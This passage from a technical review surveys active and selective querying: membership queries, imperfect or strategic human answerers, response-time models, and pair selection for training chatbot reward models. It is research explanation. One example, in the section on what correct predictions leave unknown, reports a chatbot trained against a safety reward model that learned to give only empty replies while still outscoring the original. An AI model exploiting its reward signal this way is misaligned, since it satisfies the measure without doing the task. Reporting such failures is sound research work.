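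With d features, this takes O(d(log d + log(1/ε))) questions, where ε is the allowed disagreement. For five features and 1% disagreement, the proven upper bound is about 190 questions. In Kelner's simulations, the method learned much faster than one that asked about random inputs on the current boundary. So the choice among borderline questions also matters when there is no noise.

Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, compare a learner that composes its own inputs with one that chooses from a list of random inputs. When answers are error-free and the boundary is a straight line in two dimensions, the learner choosing from a list needs on the order of 1/ε answers in the worst case, while the one composing inputs needs on the order of log(1/ε). The worst case resembles Dasgupta's circle, but a learner that can ask about points off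 the circle can narrow down the boundary's location instead of testing the listed inputs one by one.

Composing inputs doesn't help with every kind of rule. If a doctor says yes only within a narrow window of ages, a question about an age outside the window gets a no, which gives no hint of where the window is. Wang and Dughmi prove that such intervals can't be learned exponentially fast, even with composed inputs. They propose a measure of which rules can be learned that fast, but its correctness is still a conjecture.

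Diakonikolas and colleagues show how composing inputs reduces the number of questions needed when yeses are rare. If a share p of answers are yes, their method needs about 1/p questions to find the first few yeses and then about d more, up to powers of log(1/ε). For 100 features and p = 0.01, that is about 200 questions before those factors, compared with about 10,000 for a learner that chooses from arriving inputs. Their method tolerates wrong answers, but it guarantees only an error rate within a constant factor of the best possible. On the noisy disc described earlier, even the best classifier is wrong 29% of the time, so this guarantee barely constrains the weights.

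The main objection is that people may not answer questions about invented cases reliably. When Baum and Lang trained a neural network to read handwriting in 1992, many of the images their method invented were blends of characters that people could not recognise. Wang and Dughmi acknowledge that computer scientists have often considered invented inputs impractical for this reason. Ge and colleagues respond that the method may need practical tricks but can save considerable labour. They also mention a second criticism, that weights learned without a particular population of cases in mind may be of limited use.

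Fitted levels largely avoid the problem, because the patient is real and only the dose in the question is invented. The dose is also plausible once the estimate is reasonably good.

### When the level can't be fitted

Some yes/no decisions have no level to adjust. An emergency room doctor treats a patient or sends them home, and the disease determines what is at stake. A transplant centre accepts or declines the organ it is offered, and a bank officer approves or refuses a loan on terms that someone else has set. In these cases, a learner that can't compose inputs can only choose which ones to ask about, and the reasoning in Remark 3 applies.

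The algorithm by Chen and colleagues doesn't fit these cases either, because it has to search for a balanced level and then use two levels to find the scale of v. With one fixed level, skipping can help locate the boundary, but the learner can't find the scale without knowing something about the noise. If approvals are rare, the lower bound for unbalanced answers also applies.

Their algorithm is better suited to a learner that can change the level occasionally but not for every input. For example, a drug might come in only two strengths, or a shop might have to charge every customer the same price on a given day. The learner can then keep one level for thousands of inputs and ask only about those near that level's boundary.

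Comparison questions also have a fixed level, but the learner can sometimes make it adjustable. For example, it can ask whether a person would still prefer the first flat to the second if the first cost €50 more a month. If the learner can change that amount for each pair, it can make any pair borderline without inventing a flat.

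## What changes when the answers come from imperfect people?

A learner that fits its question to each case still assumes that the doctor's errors are random, independent and centred on v(x). These errors average out as answers accumulate. If the doctor makes the same mistake about every patient, or has a reason to answer falsely, more answers only increase the learner's confidence in a wrong estimate.

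### A doctor who ignores a test

Take the emergency room doctor from the single-threshold problem, with c = 0.2. The doctor looks at blood pressure and heart rate but ignores the ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Suppose half the patients in each row below have an abnormal ECG:

| Vital signs | Risk with abnormal ECG | Risk with normal ECG | Risk from vital signs alone | Doctor's decision |
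|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worrying | 50% | 5% | 27.5% | treats everyone |
| Mild | 28% | 2% | 15% | sends everyone home |

A learner that assumes the doctor uses all the evidence can't find a value of c that fits both decisions. The doctor treated someone with a 5% risk, so c would have to be at most 0.05, but sent home someone with a 28% risk, so c would have to be above 0.28.

Laidlaw and Russell solve this when the learner knows which evidence the doctor uses. The learner replaces each patient's true risk with the risk given that evidence alone, which puts c between 0.15 and 0.275, and then looks for the threshold as before. Their Theorem 4.7 covers any restricted set of rules in which raising c can only turn treatments into non-treatments. Rules that use a fixed subset of the features always meet this condition.

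The bound is the same as for a perfect doctor, except that p_c is now the density of the restricted risks around c. Ignoring a test pulls patients' apparent risks towards the average. If c is far from the average, p_c may fall, in which case the learner will need more decisions.

Often the learner suspects that the doctor ignores something but doesn't know what. It then has to find a set of rules and a value of c that together explain every decision. Theorem 4.10 guarantees an error of at most ε after about

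(α/ε + 1/ε²) × (d + log(1/δ))/p_c

decisions, leaving out logarithmic factors. Here d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how many patterns of decisions the candidate rules can produce.

The number α comes from an extra condition on the rate at which the doctor's rule disagrees with the closest rule in each rival set. If the doctor's c changed to c′, this minimum rate could grow by a factor of at most 1 + α|c′ − c|. A rival set therefore can't match the doctor well at one value of c and badly at values close to it. Laidlaw and Russell concede that the condition isn't intuitive, but they give a case where nobody can recover c without it.

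The 1/ε² appears even though this doctor never slips. The proof uses the patients whom the doctor would stop treating if c rose by ε/2. The share of them who are having heart attacks lies between c and c + ε/2, so the learner can estimate c from this group. But the group makes up only about p_c·ε of all patients, and the learner has to identify its members almost perfectly. With ε = 0.01 and p_c = 1, the proof requires a rule that disagrees with the doctor's on fewer than three patients in a million.

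If the doctor relies on only a few features, the number of decisions grows only logarithmically with the number of features on record.

Laidlaw and Russell also considered a looser description of an imperfect doctor, which requires only that the doctor's expected loss be within some small Δ of the minimum. Under this description, the learner can't determine c exactly, however many decisions it sees. With evenly spread risks, switching at t instead of c adds only (t − c)²/2 to the expected loss. If Δ is 0.0002, a doctor who switches at 0.22 could have any c from 0.20 to 0.24.

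Both theorems compare the doctor with each patient's true risk. The warfarin problem has no such standard. A doctor who forgets to look at creatinine gives the same answers as one who considers it irrelevant, so the learner will give creatinine a weight of zero in both cases.

### Answers that steer later questions

A person who understands how the learner picks its questions may answer falsely to get better questions later. *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (Echenique and Prasad, 2019) studies this problem for economics experiments in which participants are paid according to their choices. Its results are theoretical and were not tested on participants.

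Suppose an experimenter wants to know what sure amount a participant values as much as a coin flip for $8 or nothing. The possible amounts are $1 to $7, and the true answer is $3. The experimenter uses bisection, then picks one of the questions at random and pays out whatever the participant chose.

An honest participant takes $4 over the coin flip, prefers the flip to $2, and takes $3. The three possible payments are worth $4, $3 and $3 to her. If she acts as though the flip were worth $5 to her, she turns down $4, and the experimenter offers $6 and then $5, both of which she takes. The possible payments are then worth $3, $6 and $5 to her, and the experimenter records $5 instead of $3. She couldn't gain this way if the experimenter asked about all seven amounts regardless of her answers.

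One remedy is to predict the lie and correct for it. Echenique and Prasad consider offers that rise until the participant accepts. If the chance of receiving the accepted amount falls steeply enough as the amount rises, a participant whose true value is one of the possible offers overstates it by exactly one step. The experimenter can then subtract that step to recover the true value. They argue that the same payments work with bisection, which is faster.

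With ten amounts, though, the condition requires the chance of receiving each amount to be less than a twentieth of the chance of receiving the one before. Someone who accepts the fifth amount would receive it less than once in 160,000 tries, so real participants have little reason to work out their best answer.

### Paying for the last answer

For more general problems, Echenique and Prasad pay the participant according to the last question only. They call a method (τ, ν)-incentive compatible if, after enough questions, the participant can gain no more than τ by answering dishonestly, with probability at least 1 − ν. The number of questions this takes is the method's incentive-compatible complexity. The method must also estimate an honest participant's preferences to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The incentive-compatible learning complexity is the larger of the question counts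 for these two requirements.

Their main result concerns a participant's beliefs about which of n outcomes will occur, such as rain, snow or sunshine. The obvious method bisects each probability separately and takes about n log(n/ε) questions. But a participant can gain by pretending to be almost certain of whichever outcome comes last, because the final question then offers a large sure payment.

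Their alternative builds its questions from the spherical scoring rule, which assigns a set of payments to every belief. For someone who thinks rain has an 80% chance, the best payments are the ones for that belief: 97 cents if it rains and 24 cents if it doesn't. She expects to earn 82 cents from them on average. The payments for a 60% belief are 83 and 55 cents, which she expects to average only 78 cents. Each question offers the payments for two beliefs that fit the answers so far. By the end, all the remaining beliefs are close to the one the participant has been reporting, so if she has lied substantially, she has to choose between payments that are worth less to her than those for her true belief.

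Theorem 1.2 puts the learning complexity at

O(n^(3/2) · log n · max(log(n/ε), log(1/τ))).

When τ isn't much smaller than ε, this is about √n·log n times as many questions as the obvious method needs. Echenique and Prasad describe the difference as subpolynomial, which is true in ε but not in n.

The analysis assumes error-free answers and a learner that composes its own questions, so it doesn't cover a learner that skips some of the inputs it receives. That kind of learner may also be vulnerable to an expert who charges by the question. Chen and colleagues' search for a balanced level continues as long as the answers stay close to 50–50, so the expert could prolong it by answering at random. In Robertson and colleagues' cooperative game, the doctor has no motive to do this because both players want an accurate estimate.

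### Choosing whom to ask

If several people share the same v and differ only in how noisy their answers are, mixing their answers does not move the boundary, because each person is equally likely to say yes or no there. Mixing does distort estimates of scale based on how consistent the answers are, but not estimates from the two-level method.

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) lets the learner choose which person, or teacher, to ask. A teacher comparing two options picks the better one with a probability given by the logistic function of βΔ, where Δ is the gap in utility and β is the teacher's reliability. Teachers can also charge different prices.

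A less reliable teacher can be more useful than a more reliable one. In one of the paper's examples, a system that recommends conferences to a student asks professors which types of paper are more relevant. Benchmark papers score 5, and the system has to find out whether applied papers score 8 or 6. A highly reliable professor (β = 50) always picks the applied paper in both cases, so the answers don't show how large the gap is. A less reliable professor picks the benchmark paper by mistake more often when the gap is small, so the system can estimate the gap from how often that happens.

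Too much noise also makes each answer much less informative. The information formula for logistic noise gives a best β of about 0.8 for a gap of 3. A professor with that β provides roughly 2,000 times as much information per answer as the paper's noisy professor, whose β is 0.01.

Freedman and colleagues' method keeps a probability for each possible set of utilities and simulates future steps to decide whether to ask someone or act on what it has learned so far. They tested it with simulated professors on 20 versions of the conference problem, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps each. It learned the relevance scores much more accurately when it chose the professor than when it got a random one. In a second simulation, the "teachers" were three kinds of COVID-19 test.

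The paper also gives bounds on the number of questions. They depend on p, the chance of a correct answer for the least reliable teacher and the smallest utility gap. Theorem 4.3 states that learning the utilities with confidence κ takes at most

r(1 − p)/(pκ)

questions, where r is the number of correct answers the learner needs. This can't be right as written, because the number falls as the required confidence rises. The same argument, with Markov's inequality applied correctly, puts 1 − κ in place of κ and limits the number of wrong answers before the r-th correct one. The lower bound in Theorem 4.4 has a separate error, since its proof divides by a negative logarithm without reversing the inequality.

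Even the corrected upper bound doesn't directly show how many extra answers the learner needs when the gap is small. As the gap shrinks, p falls towards one half, so (1 − p)/p never exceeds 1, but the learner doesn't know which answers are correct. If βΔ is 0.1, the teacher picks the better option 52.5% of the time, and the learner needs about 400 answers for even weak evidence of which option is better. The bound can only account for these extra answers through r, which Freedman and colleagues estimate from simulations instead of deriving.

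### When people decline to answer

People can also refuse to answer. Some abandoned the heart-transplant survey partway through. A doctor may refuse a request, for example because a biopsy would go against normal practice, and a fraud investigator may decline a case that looks innocent.

Gao, Yin and Saar-Tsechansky (2024), in *SEL-BALD*, study a learner that pays for these refusals. In their experiments, the person spends 1 unit of effort examining each case and 5 more if they agree to label it. The learner has a budget of 450. The simplest test uses artificial cases with two features and a simulated person who refuses every case on one side of the space. Converted from shares of the budget to approximate counts, the results were:

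| How the learner picks cases | Cases examined | Labels received | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 410 | 8 | 78% |
| Most informative, ignoring refusals | 430 | 5 | 55% |
| Most informative, weighted by the estimated chance of a label | 180 | 55 | 76% |
| The same, with optimistic estimates and a bonus for learning who gets refused | 240 | 42 | 99% |

The learner that ignored refusals did worse than choosing cases at random because it kept sending cases the person would never label. The third method received the most labels but rarely tried regions where it wrongly predicted a refusal, so it missed part of the boundary. The last method explored those regions. If every case is equally likely to get a label, refusals don't change which case is best to ask about.

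Gao and colleagues found similar patterns with loan records and images of handwritten digits, but a formula generated every refusal in the paper. They also measured accuracy only on cases the person might label, which doesn't test a learner whose utility estimate has to hold for every allowed input, including those the person always refuses to label.

In a concurrent paper, Robinson and colleagues (2024) consider customers who ignore an advertisement, so the seller never learns whether they would have bought the product.

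For a threshold question, it matters whether a refusal depends on the answer the person would have given. If the doctor refuses half of all borderline cases at random, the learner needs twice as many requests there but still finds the right boundary. Suppose instead that the doctor, when asked whether a patient needs at least b milligrams, gives every yes but withholds half of the noes. The learner then gets equal numbers of yeses and noes where the true chance of a yes is one third. With the logistic noise from the warfarin example, it overestimates every dose by about 0.35 mg, and more answers don't reduce this error.

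### Fewer questions, but not always less time

Counting questions assumes that they are all equally tiring. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) timed people recruited online as they judged whether words were positive or negative. After excluding those who failed attention checks, they had times for 83 people who picked the most positive word in a set and 63 who ranked a whole set. Most participants did both tasks, answering 20 questions of each kind.

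The researchers then measured learning with simulated annotators, whose answers they drew from existing human ratings of the words. Multiplying the number of questions by the modelled time for each gives the last column:

| Question | Seconds per question | Questions to reach 75% accuracy | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick one of four words and label it | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
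| Rank four words and mark where positive ends | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking cuts the number of questions by 85% but the time by only 42%. Picking one word takes slightly less time overall than ranking, although it requires more than twice as many questions. When Martín-Urcelay and colleagues chose questions by information per second, ranking ten words at a time was best, and they report a time saving of more than 57% over single labels. These savings are approximate because the 4.4 seconds for a single label seems to be an average of the two fitted formulas at a set size of one, not a separate measurement.

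Their time model depends on the type of question and the number of words, but not on how borderline the words are. A learner that skips easy inputs leaves the person with only the hard ones, so its time model needs to include that difficulty.

Psychologists usually describe such choices with the drift-diffusion model. In this model, evidence builds up noisily, at an average rate proportional to the difference in utility, and the person answers when the total reaches an upper or lower limit. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that the model predicts faster answers for larger differences, and that measured response times often correlate with utility differences estimated from choices alone.

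The model also implies the logistic curve for the answers themselves, so it can put a time on each margin z, measured in noise scales as before. With the limits at ±1/2, as in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), the average deliberation time is tanh(z/2)/(2z):

| Margin z | Deliberation time (boundary = 1) | Information from the answer | Information from the answer and its timing |
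|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.197 | 0.231 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.105 | 0.190 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.018 | 0.121 |

A borderline question takes about twice as long as one at a margin of 4 but provides 14 times as much information, so it is still the better use of the person's time. However, asking only near the boundary saves proportionally less time than it saves answers. On the disc with logistic noise and a margin of 4 at the edge, it halves the number of answers but cuts deliberation time by a factor of only about 1.6. For a very consistent doctor, with a margin of 100 at the edge, it cuts the number of answers by a factor of 39 but deliberation time by a factor of about 4.

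### Using the response time as data

The last column of the table is for a learner that also records how long each answer takes. A faster yes suggests a larger margin, so easy questions become informative. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* uses the ratio of choice to response time, which measures the size of a preference as well as its direction.

In the drift-diffusion model, the information in an answer and its timing is exactly proportional to the average deliberation time, so each second of deliberation yields the same amount of information however close the decision is. Picking borderline inputs still reduces the number of questions, but it no longer saves deliberation time.

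*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) gives a method for fitting preferences to choices and response times together, which converges at a rate of 1/n under this model. The rate is presumably for squared error, so reaching an error of ε would again take about 1/ε² answers. Many experiments already record time stamps, so collecting response times may take no extra work.

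Response times may also help when people differ in what they value and the learner doesn't know who gave which answer. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) cites a proof that, in that case, learning from choices alone can't be both consistent (right in the long run) and sample-efficient, so it adds response times and gives each person their own drift.

Real response times also include time spent reading the case and any interruptions, which the table leaves out. If reading takes as long as the slowest deliberation, a borderline question provides about 1.5 times as much information per second as one at a margin of 4, even for a learner that uses response times.

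## Does selective querying save human labels when reward models are trained?

Engineers who train chatbots collect tens of thousands of comparisons between replies, so even a small saving per question adds up. The reward model they fit to these comparisons is a utility function for AI outputs. It is usually a neural network that turns a prompt and a reply into a list of features, then adds these up with learned weights to get a score called the reward. Engineers usually assume that people's choices have logistic noise, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

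If the features are fixed and the pairs are varied enough, training a reward model is the linear problem with a known noise curve. Picking pairs well can then reduce the constant but not improve the passive rate of 1/ε². Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, prove that their learner needs about d²/Δ² answers however many prompts arrive, where Δ is the smallest gap in reward between the best reply to a prompt and any worse one. This is the passive count of d²/ε² with Δ in place of ε. In a real reward model the features also change during training, so the theory is only a rough guide.

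### How to pick the pairs

One rule is to skip every pair whose answer the reward model already predicts confidently. In the version that Ji and colleagues tested on a chatbot, the learner computes the predicted gap in reward between the two replies and asks only if the gap is below a threshold, such as 1.5. At that threshold, it asks when it gives the favourite less than an 82% chance of winning. For the other pairs, it trains on its own guess, called a pseudo-label, as if someone had given that answer. (The formula in the paper has the inequality backwards, but the results show that a higher threshold leads to more questions.)

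The d²/Δ² bound doesn't cover this rule, because the bound applies to a learner that skips a pair when the difference in features resembles those it has already asked about, regardless of the predicted gap.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) also treats near-ties as the informative pairs. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025), the learner sends only the uncertain pairs to a strong and presumably expensive language model, which labels them rather than a human.

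A second approach is to train several reward models from different random weights and ask about the pair on which their predictions vary most. This separates a real near-tie, where every model predicts about 50%, from a pair the models haven't learned to judge.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use Fisher information instead. If z is the difference between the two replies' features and p is the predicted chance that the first one wins, the pair contributes the matrix

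p(1 − p) · z zᵀ.

The learner adds up these matrices over a batch of pairs and looks for the batch whose total has the largest determinant. A larger determinant means the weights compatible with the answers occupy a smaller volume. There are too many ways to pick 500 pairs out of 20,000 to try them all, so Shen and colleagues calculate, for each pair, how fast the determinant would grow if that pair counted slightly more, and take the 500 pairs with the highest rates.

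### Five pairs, two questions

Suppose replies differ only in accuracy and warmth. Three reward models all give accuracy a weight of 2, but they give warmth weights of −1, 0 and 1. The learner can ask about two of these five pairs:

| Pair | First reply's lead in accuracy | First reply's lead in warmth | Average predicted gap in reward | Chance that the first reply wins, by model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
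| A | 0.05 | 0 | 0.1 | 52%, 52%, 52% |
| B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 12%, 50%, 88% |
| C | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 17%, 55%, 88% |
| D | 1 | 0 | 2 | 88%, 88%, 88% |
| E | 2 | 0 | 4 | 98%, 98%, 98% |

With a threshold of 1.5, the rule skips D and E. If it can ask about only two of the others, it picks A and B, which are closest to a tie. Asking about A is a waste because its two replies are almost the same. An answer about D is much easier to predict, yet it carries about 170 times as much information about the weight on accuracy as an answer about A.

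The learner chooses B and C because the models disagree on them, and both are about warmth. It never checks the weight on accuracy because the three models agree on it, even though they could all be wrong.

The determinant is largest for B and D, one pair for each weight. Shen and colleagues also describe a version that includes the information from earlier answers. If those answers had already settled the weight on accuracy, that version would choose B and C.

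Some researchers reverse the skip rule and pick the pairs with the largest predicted gap, here D and E. Such pairs can still be informative. Pair E provides about two thirds as much information about accuracy as D, because its replies differ so much in accuracy.

### A tenfold saving, partly from selection

The largest reported saving comes from Google DeepMind. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma chatbot. The chatbot wrote 16 replies to each prompt. An ensemble of 100 small networks attached to the reward model predicted the outcome of every possible comparison between replies, and the learner queried the pair on which the predictions varied most. The researchers updated both the reward model and the chatbot after every 64 answers.

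With fewer than 20,000 labels, this chatbot did as well as one trained on 200,000 labels by the offline method, which collects all its comparisons on the original chatbot's responses before training starts. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asked whether a remark about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair with the least disagreement, which is the kind the ensemble helps avoid, was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The pair with the most disagreement was "positive" and "Neutral."

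The tenfold saving doesn't come from selection alone, because the chatbot also kept improving while the labels came in. Another version made the same continual updates but picked two of the 16 replies at random to compare, and it also did much better than the offline method. Asghari and colleagues report savings only relative to the offline method, so the share due to selection is unclear. They also predict a thousandfold saving at one million labels, but they get this figure by extending fitted curves well beyond the 200,000 labels they used.

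The labels in this experiment came from a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, not from people. That model had been trained on human choices, and it was also used to evaluate the final chatbots.

Shen and colleagues isolate the effect of selection better. They compared eight rules for picking pairs on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, using features from three language models with two to eight billion parameters. An existing reward model supplied the labels. For the same number of labels, reward models trained on pairs picked by the Fisher information rule ordered replies more accurately than those trained with the other rules, and their results varied less between runs. The rule worked better when the learner retrained after every 125 labels than after every 1,000, presumably because more up-to-date predictions lead to better choices of pairs.

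### When the most uncertain pairs don't help

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, found much less benefit from asking about uncertain pairs. They collected replies to each prompt from 30 language models, picked one pair per prompt, and had another language model judge it. They then used the resulting comparisons, about 60,000 for each rule, in two ways. One was to train a reward model. The other was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Both started from the same model with eight billion parameters, and the table shows how far each benchmark score rose:

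| How the pair was picked | Rise in reward-model score | Rise in chatbot's average score |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.278 | 0.046 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 0.297 | 0.016 |
| Two replies that each seem likely to be the best | 0.224 | 0.023 |
| Largest gap in reward that seems plausible | 0.339 | 0.120 |
| One reply from a small model and one from a large model, with no labels | 0.100 | 0.137 |

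Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 in the first column and 0.008 in the second as noise. By that standard, picking the most uncertain comparison was no better than picking at random for the reward model and worse for the chatbot. Picking two promising replies was worse than random for both, because it mostly produced pairs of good replies that differed little.

The rule that selected pairs with large gaps worked best for the reward model. For that model, about 40,000 selected pairs worked as well as the full dataset of random pairs, a modest saving in labels. For the chatbot, 5,000 to 10,000 selected pairs worked better than 60,000 random pairs.

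Melikidze and colleagues attribute the advantage of large gaps to better labels, since a judge makes fewer mistakes when one reply is clearly better. The last row of the table suggests another reason. That method assumes that the larger model wrote the better reply, so its gain for the chatbot can't come from informative answers. DPO also trains the chatbot on each pair, making the better reply more likely and the worse one less likely. A pair with an obvious winner can therefore be useful for training even if asking which reply is better yields little information.

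In the experiment by Ji and colleagues, too, skipping questions saved labels only when the learner still trained on the pairs it had skipped. They started with 62,000 stored comparisons, which they describe as human, and revealed a label only when the learner asked for it. With about 32,000 of these labels, plus pseudo-labels for the confident pairs it skipped, their chatbot averaged 59.01 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 58.66 for ordinary DPO with all the labels. When they left out the confident pairs instead of pseudo-labeling them, the average fell to about 58.5, even with 38,000 to 43,000 labels. Ordinary DPO reached 58.60 with about 36,000.

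### Random selection as a strong competitor

Choosing pairs of replies with a large predicted gap doesn't always help either. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues used DPO to train four chatbots with about two to seven billion parameters, collecting new comparisons from each chatbot as it learned. Reward models or versions of GPT-5 labelled the comparisons. The learner first picked the prompts for which the chatbot was least certain what to write, and then the pairs of replies with the largest predicted gap.

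They measured how often a judge preferred a chatbot's replies after DPO training to its replies before. On prompts about harmlessness, selection gave a higher average win rate than random choice in six of the 12 combinations of chatbot and judge. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, random choice had the higher win rate for all three chatbots, by as much as 85% to 66%. Each round of questions and training also took about 20 times as long with selection, at 181 seconds instead of nine.

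Selection did help prevent some severe failures. When Gemma 2B learned from the two weakest judges, random choice lowered its accuracy on general benchmarks by about 10 to 12 percentage points on average, while selection left it almost unchanged. Each average covers three runs, and the results vary enormously between runs. Oh and colleagues attribute this variation to a few runs in which the chatbot collapsed.

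This result may differ from that of Melikidze and colleagues because the replies came from different sources. Thirty language models of different sizes produce some very good and some very poor replies, so many pairs have the large gaps between replies that the rule selects for. Replies from a single chatbot are more alike. Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs from the current chatbot are already good training material, so selection can improve on them only slightly.

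Asghari and colleagues also used replies from a single chatbot, but they had a separate reward model with an uncertainty measure. When they trained the chatbot without a reward model, the results weren't competitive. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, so selecting queries by disagreement or Fisher information might still help. They also leave open whether their result holds for much larger models.

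### Labels from a crowd

A robotics study gives the clearest warning about human labels. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) trained reward models for 12 simulated control tasks. The learner started with eight labelled pairs of short recordings and could request labels for 60 more, chosen from a pool of 150,000. It picked the pair with the highest expected information gain, which is how much the answer should reduce its uncertainty about the reward model's weights.

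In tests with simulated answers, 5% to 15% of which were wrong, this rule beat random choice for four of the five ways of measuring the reward model's uncertainty. With the two best uncertainty measures, selecting by disagreement or closeness to a tie instead gave no overall gain over random choice.

Zhou and Biyik then replaced the simulated answers with crowdsourced labels that other researchers had collected. None of the five methods predicted these labels well, and selection no longer beat random choice for any of them. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the people wanted different things, so no single reward function could describe their choices. A learner that models them as one person may then keep selecting pairs on which they disagree. *ActiveDPO* (2025) similarly predicts that selection methods will perform alike on very noisy datasets.

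### What correct predictions leave unknown

As the example of the two flats showed, a model can predict comparisons held out from training without good estimates of the weights. Reward models have other gaps of this kind.

Comparing two replies to the same prompt cancels anything the prompt adds to both rewards, just as it cancels the intercept. Such comparisons therefore can't show whether a good poem is worth more than a mediocre medical answer. Shen and colleagues also tested comparisons between replies to different prompts, which can show this, and found that they usually made learning more efficient for every selection rule. The replies' features probably differ more when the prompts differ too.

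The scale of the reward can also matter, and a ranking of the replies doesn't show it. Engineers usually train a chatbot to maximise its reward minus a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty.

Held-out comparisons also tend to contain ordinary replies, while training pushes a chatbot towards whatever scores highest. In one run by Oh and colleagues, Gemma 2B was trained with Beaver, a reward model built to judge safety. After 500 steps, all 16 of its test replies were empty, yet Beaver still scored the trained chatbot above the original more than 70% of the time. Empty replies are at least harmless, but a reward model that ranks ordinary replies correctly can still misjudge replies like these.

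More accurate reward models don't necessarily lead to better behaviour. Zhou and Biyik used their reward models to train simulated robots, and the robots performed about equally well even though some of the models predicted preferences much better than others.

### Asking only what could change behaviour

Some of the missing information is harmless. For example, choosing a chatbot's answer to a medical question doesn't require comparing the reward for that answer with the reward for a poem. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues propose learning a reward only in the respects that change behaviour, and asking no questions about the rest.

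The designer first chooses a function f that measures how similarly two reward functions behave, for instance by comparing how they rank a set of likely outcomes. The learner then

1. draws many reward functions that are plausible given the answers so far;
2. takes a possible question and, for each answer to it, gives more weight to pairs of reward functions that both make that answer likely;
3. averages f over these weighted pairs, and then over the answers according to how likely they are;
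4. asks the question with the highest average.

The learner uses the same draws for every possible question, which keeps the calculation manageable. It compares plausible reward functions with one another because it doesn't know the person's true reward function and so can't compare its estimates with it.

Suppose a company wants to know whether a customer prefers long or short replies from its chatbot and whether the customer likes slang. All four combinations are equally likely and the customer answers without error, so each question has an information gain of one bit. But if the chatbot will write only legal summaries, which never contain slang, the customer's taste for slang can't affect what it does.

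Let f be 1 if two reward functions agree, meaning they rank all summaries in the same order, and 0 otherwise. Two plausible reward functions drawn at random agree half the time. After an answer about slang, they still agree half the time, but after an answer about length, they always agree. The learner therefore asks about length and can then stop.

Ellis and colleagues tested the method on three problems in which the learner asked about one setting and had to use the learned reward in another. In the first, artificial outcomes had 15 features, ten of which were distributed differently in the new setting. In the second, the learner asked where a simulated robot arm should hold a spoon when feeding a patient, and a different arm then used the answers. In the third, which used Reddit comments, the learner asked which of two comments on a veterinary forum was better written, and had to judge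 comments on a philosophy forum.

In all three tests, the method learned rewards that carried over better than those learned by maximising information gain, by up to 85%. A computer program gave all the answers, and about 95% of them agreed with the true reward. The rewards were also simple. For example, the one for comments was a weighted sum of scores for readability, sentiment and relevance. Ellis and colleagues leave reward models based on large neural networks to future work, because their method needs to draw plausible reward functions, which is difficult with so many parameters. Zhou and Biyik's method might help, because it makes such draws with less computation by varying the network's weights in only 200 directions.

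The designer also has to know in advance where the reward will be used. If the company later lets its chatbot write informal messages, the learner will have no data on whether the customer likes slang.
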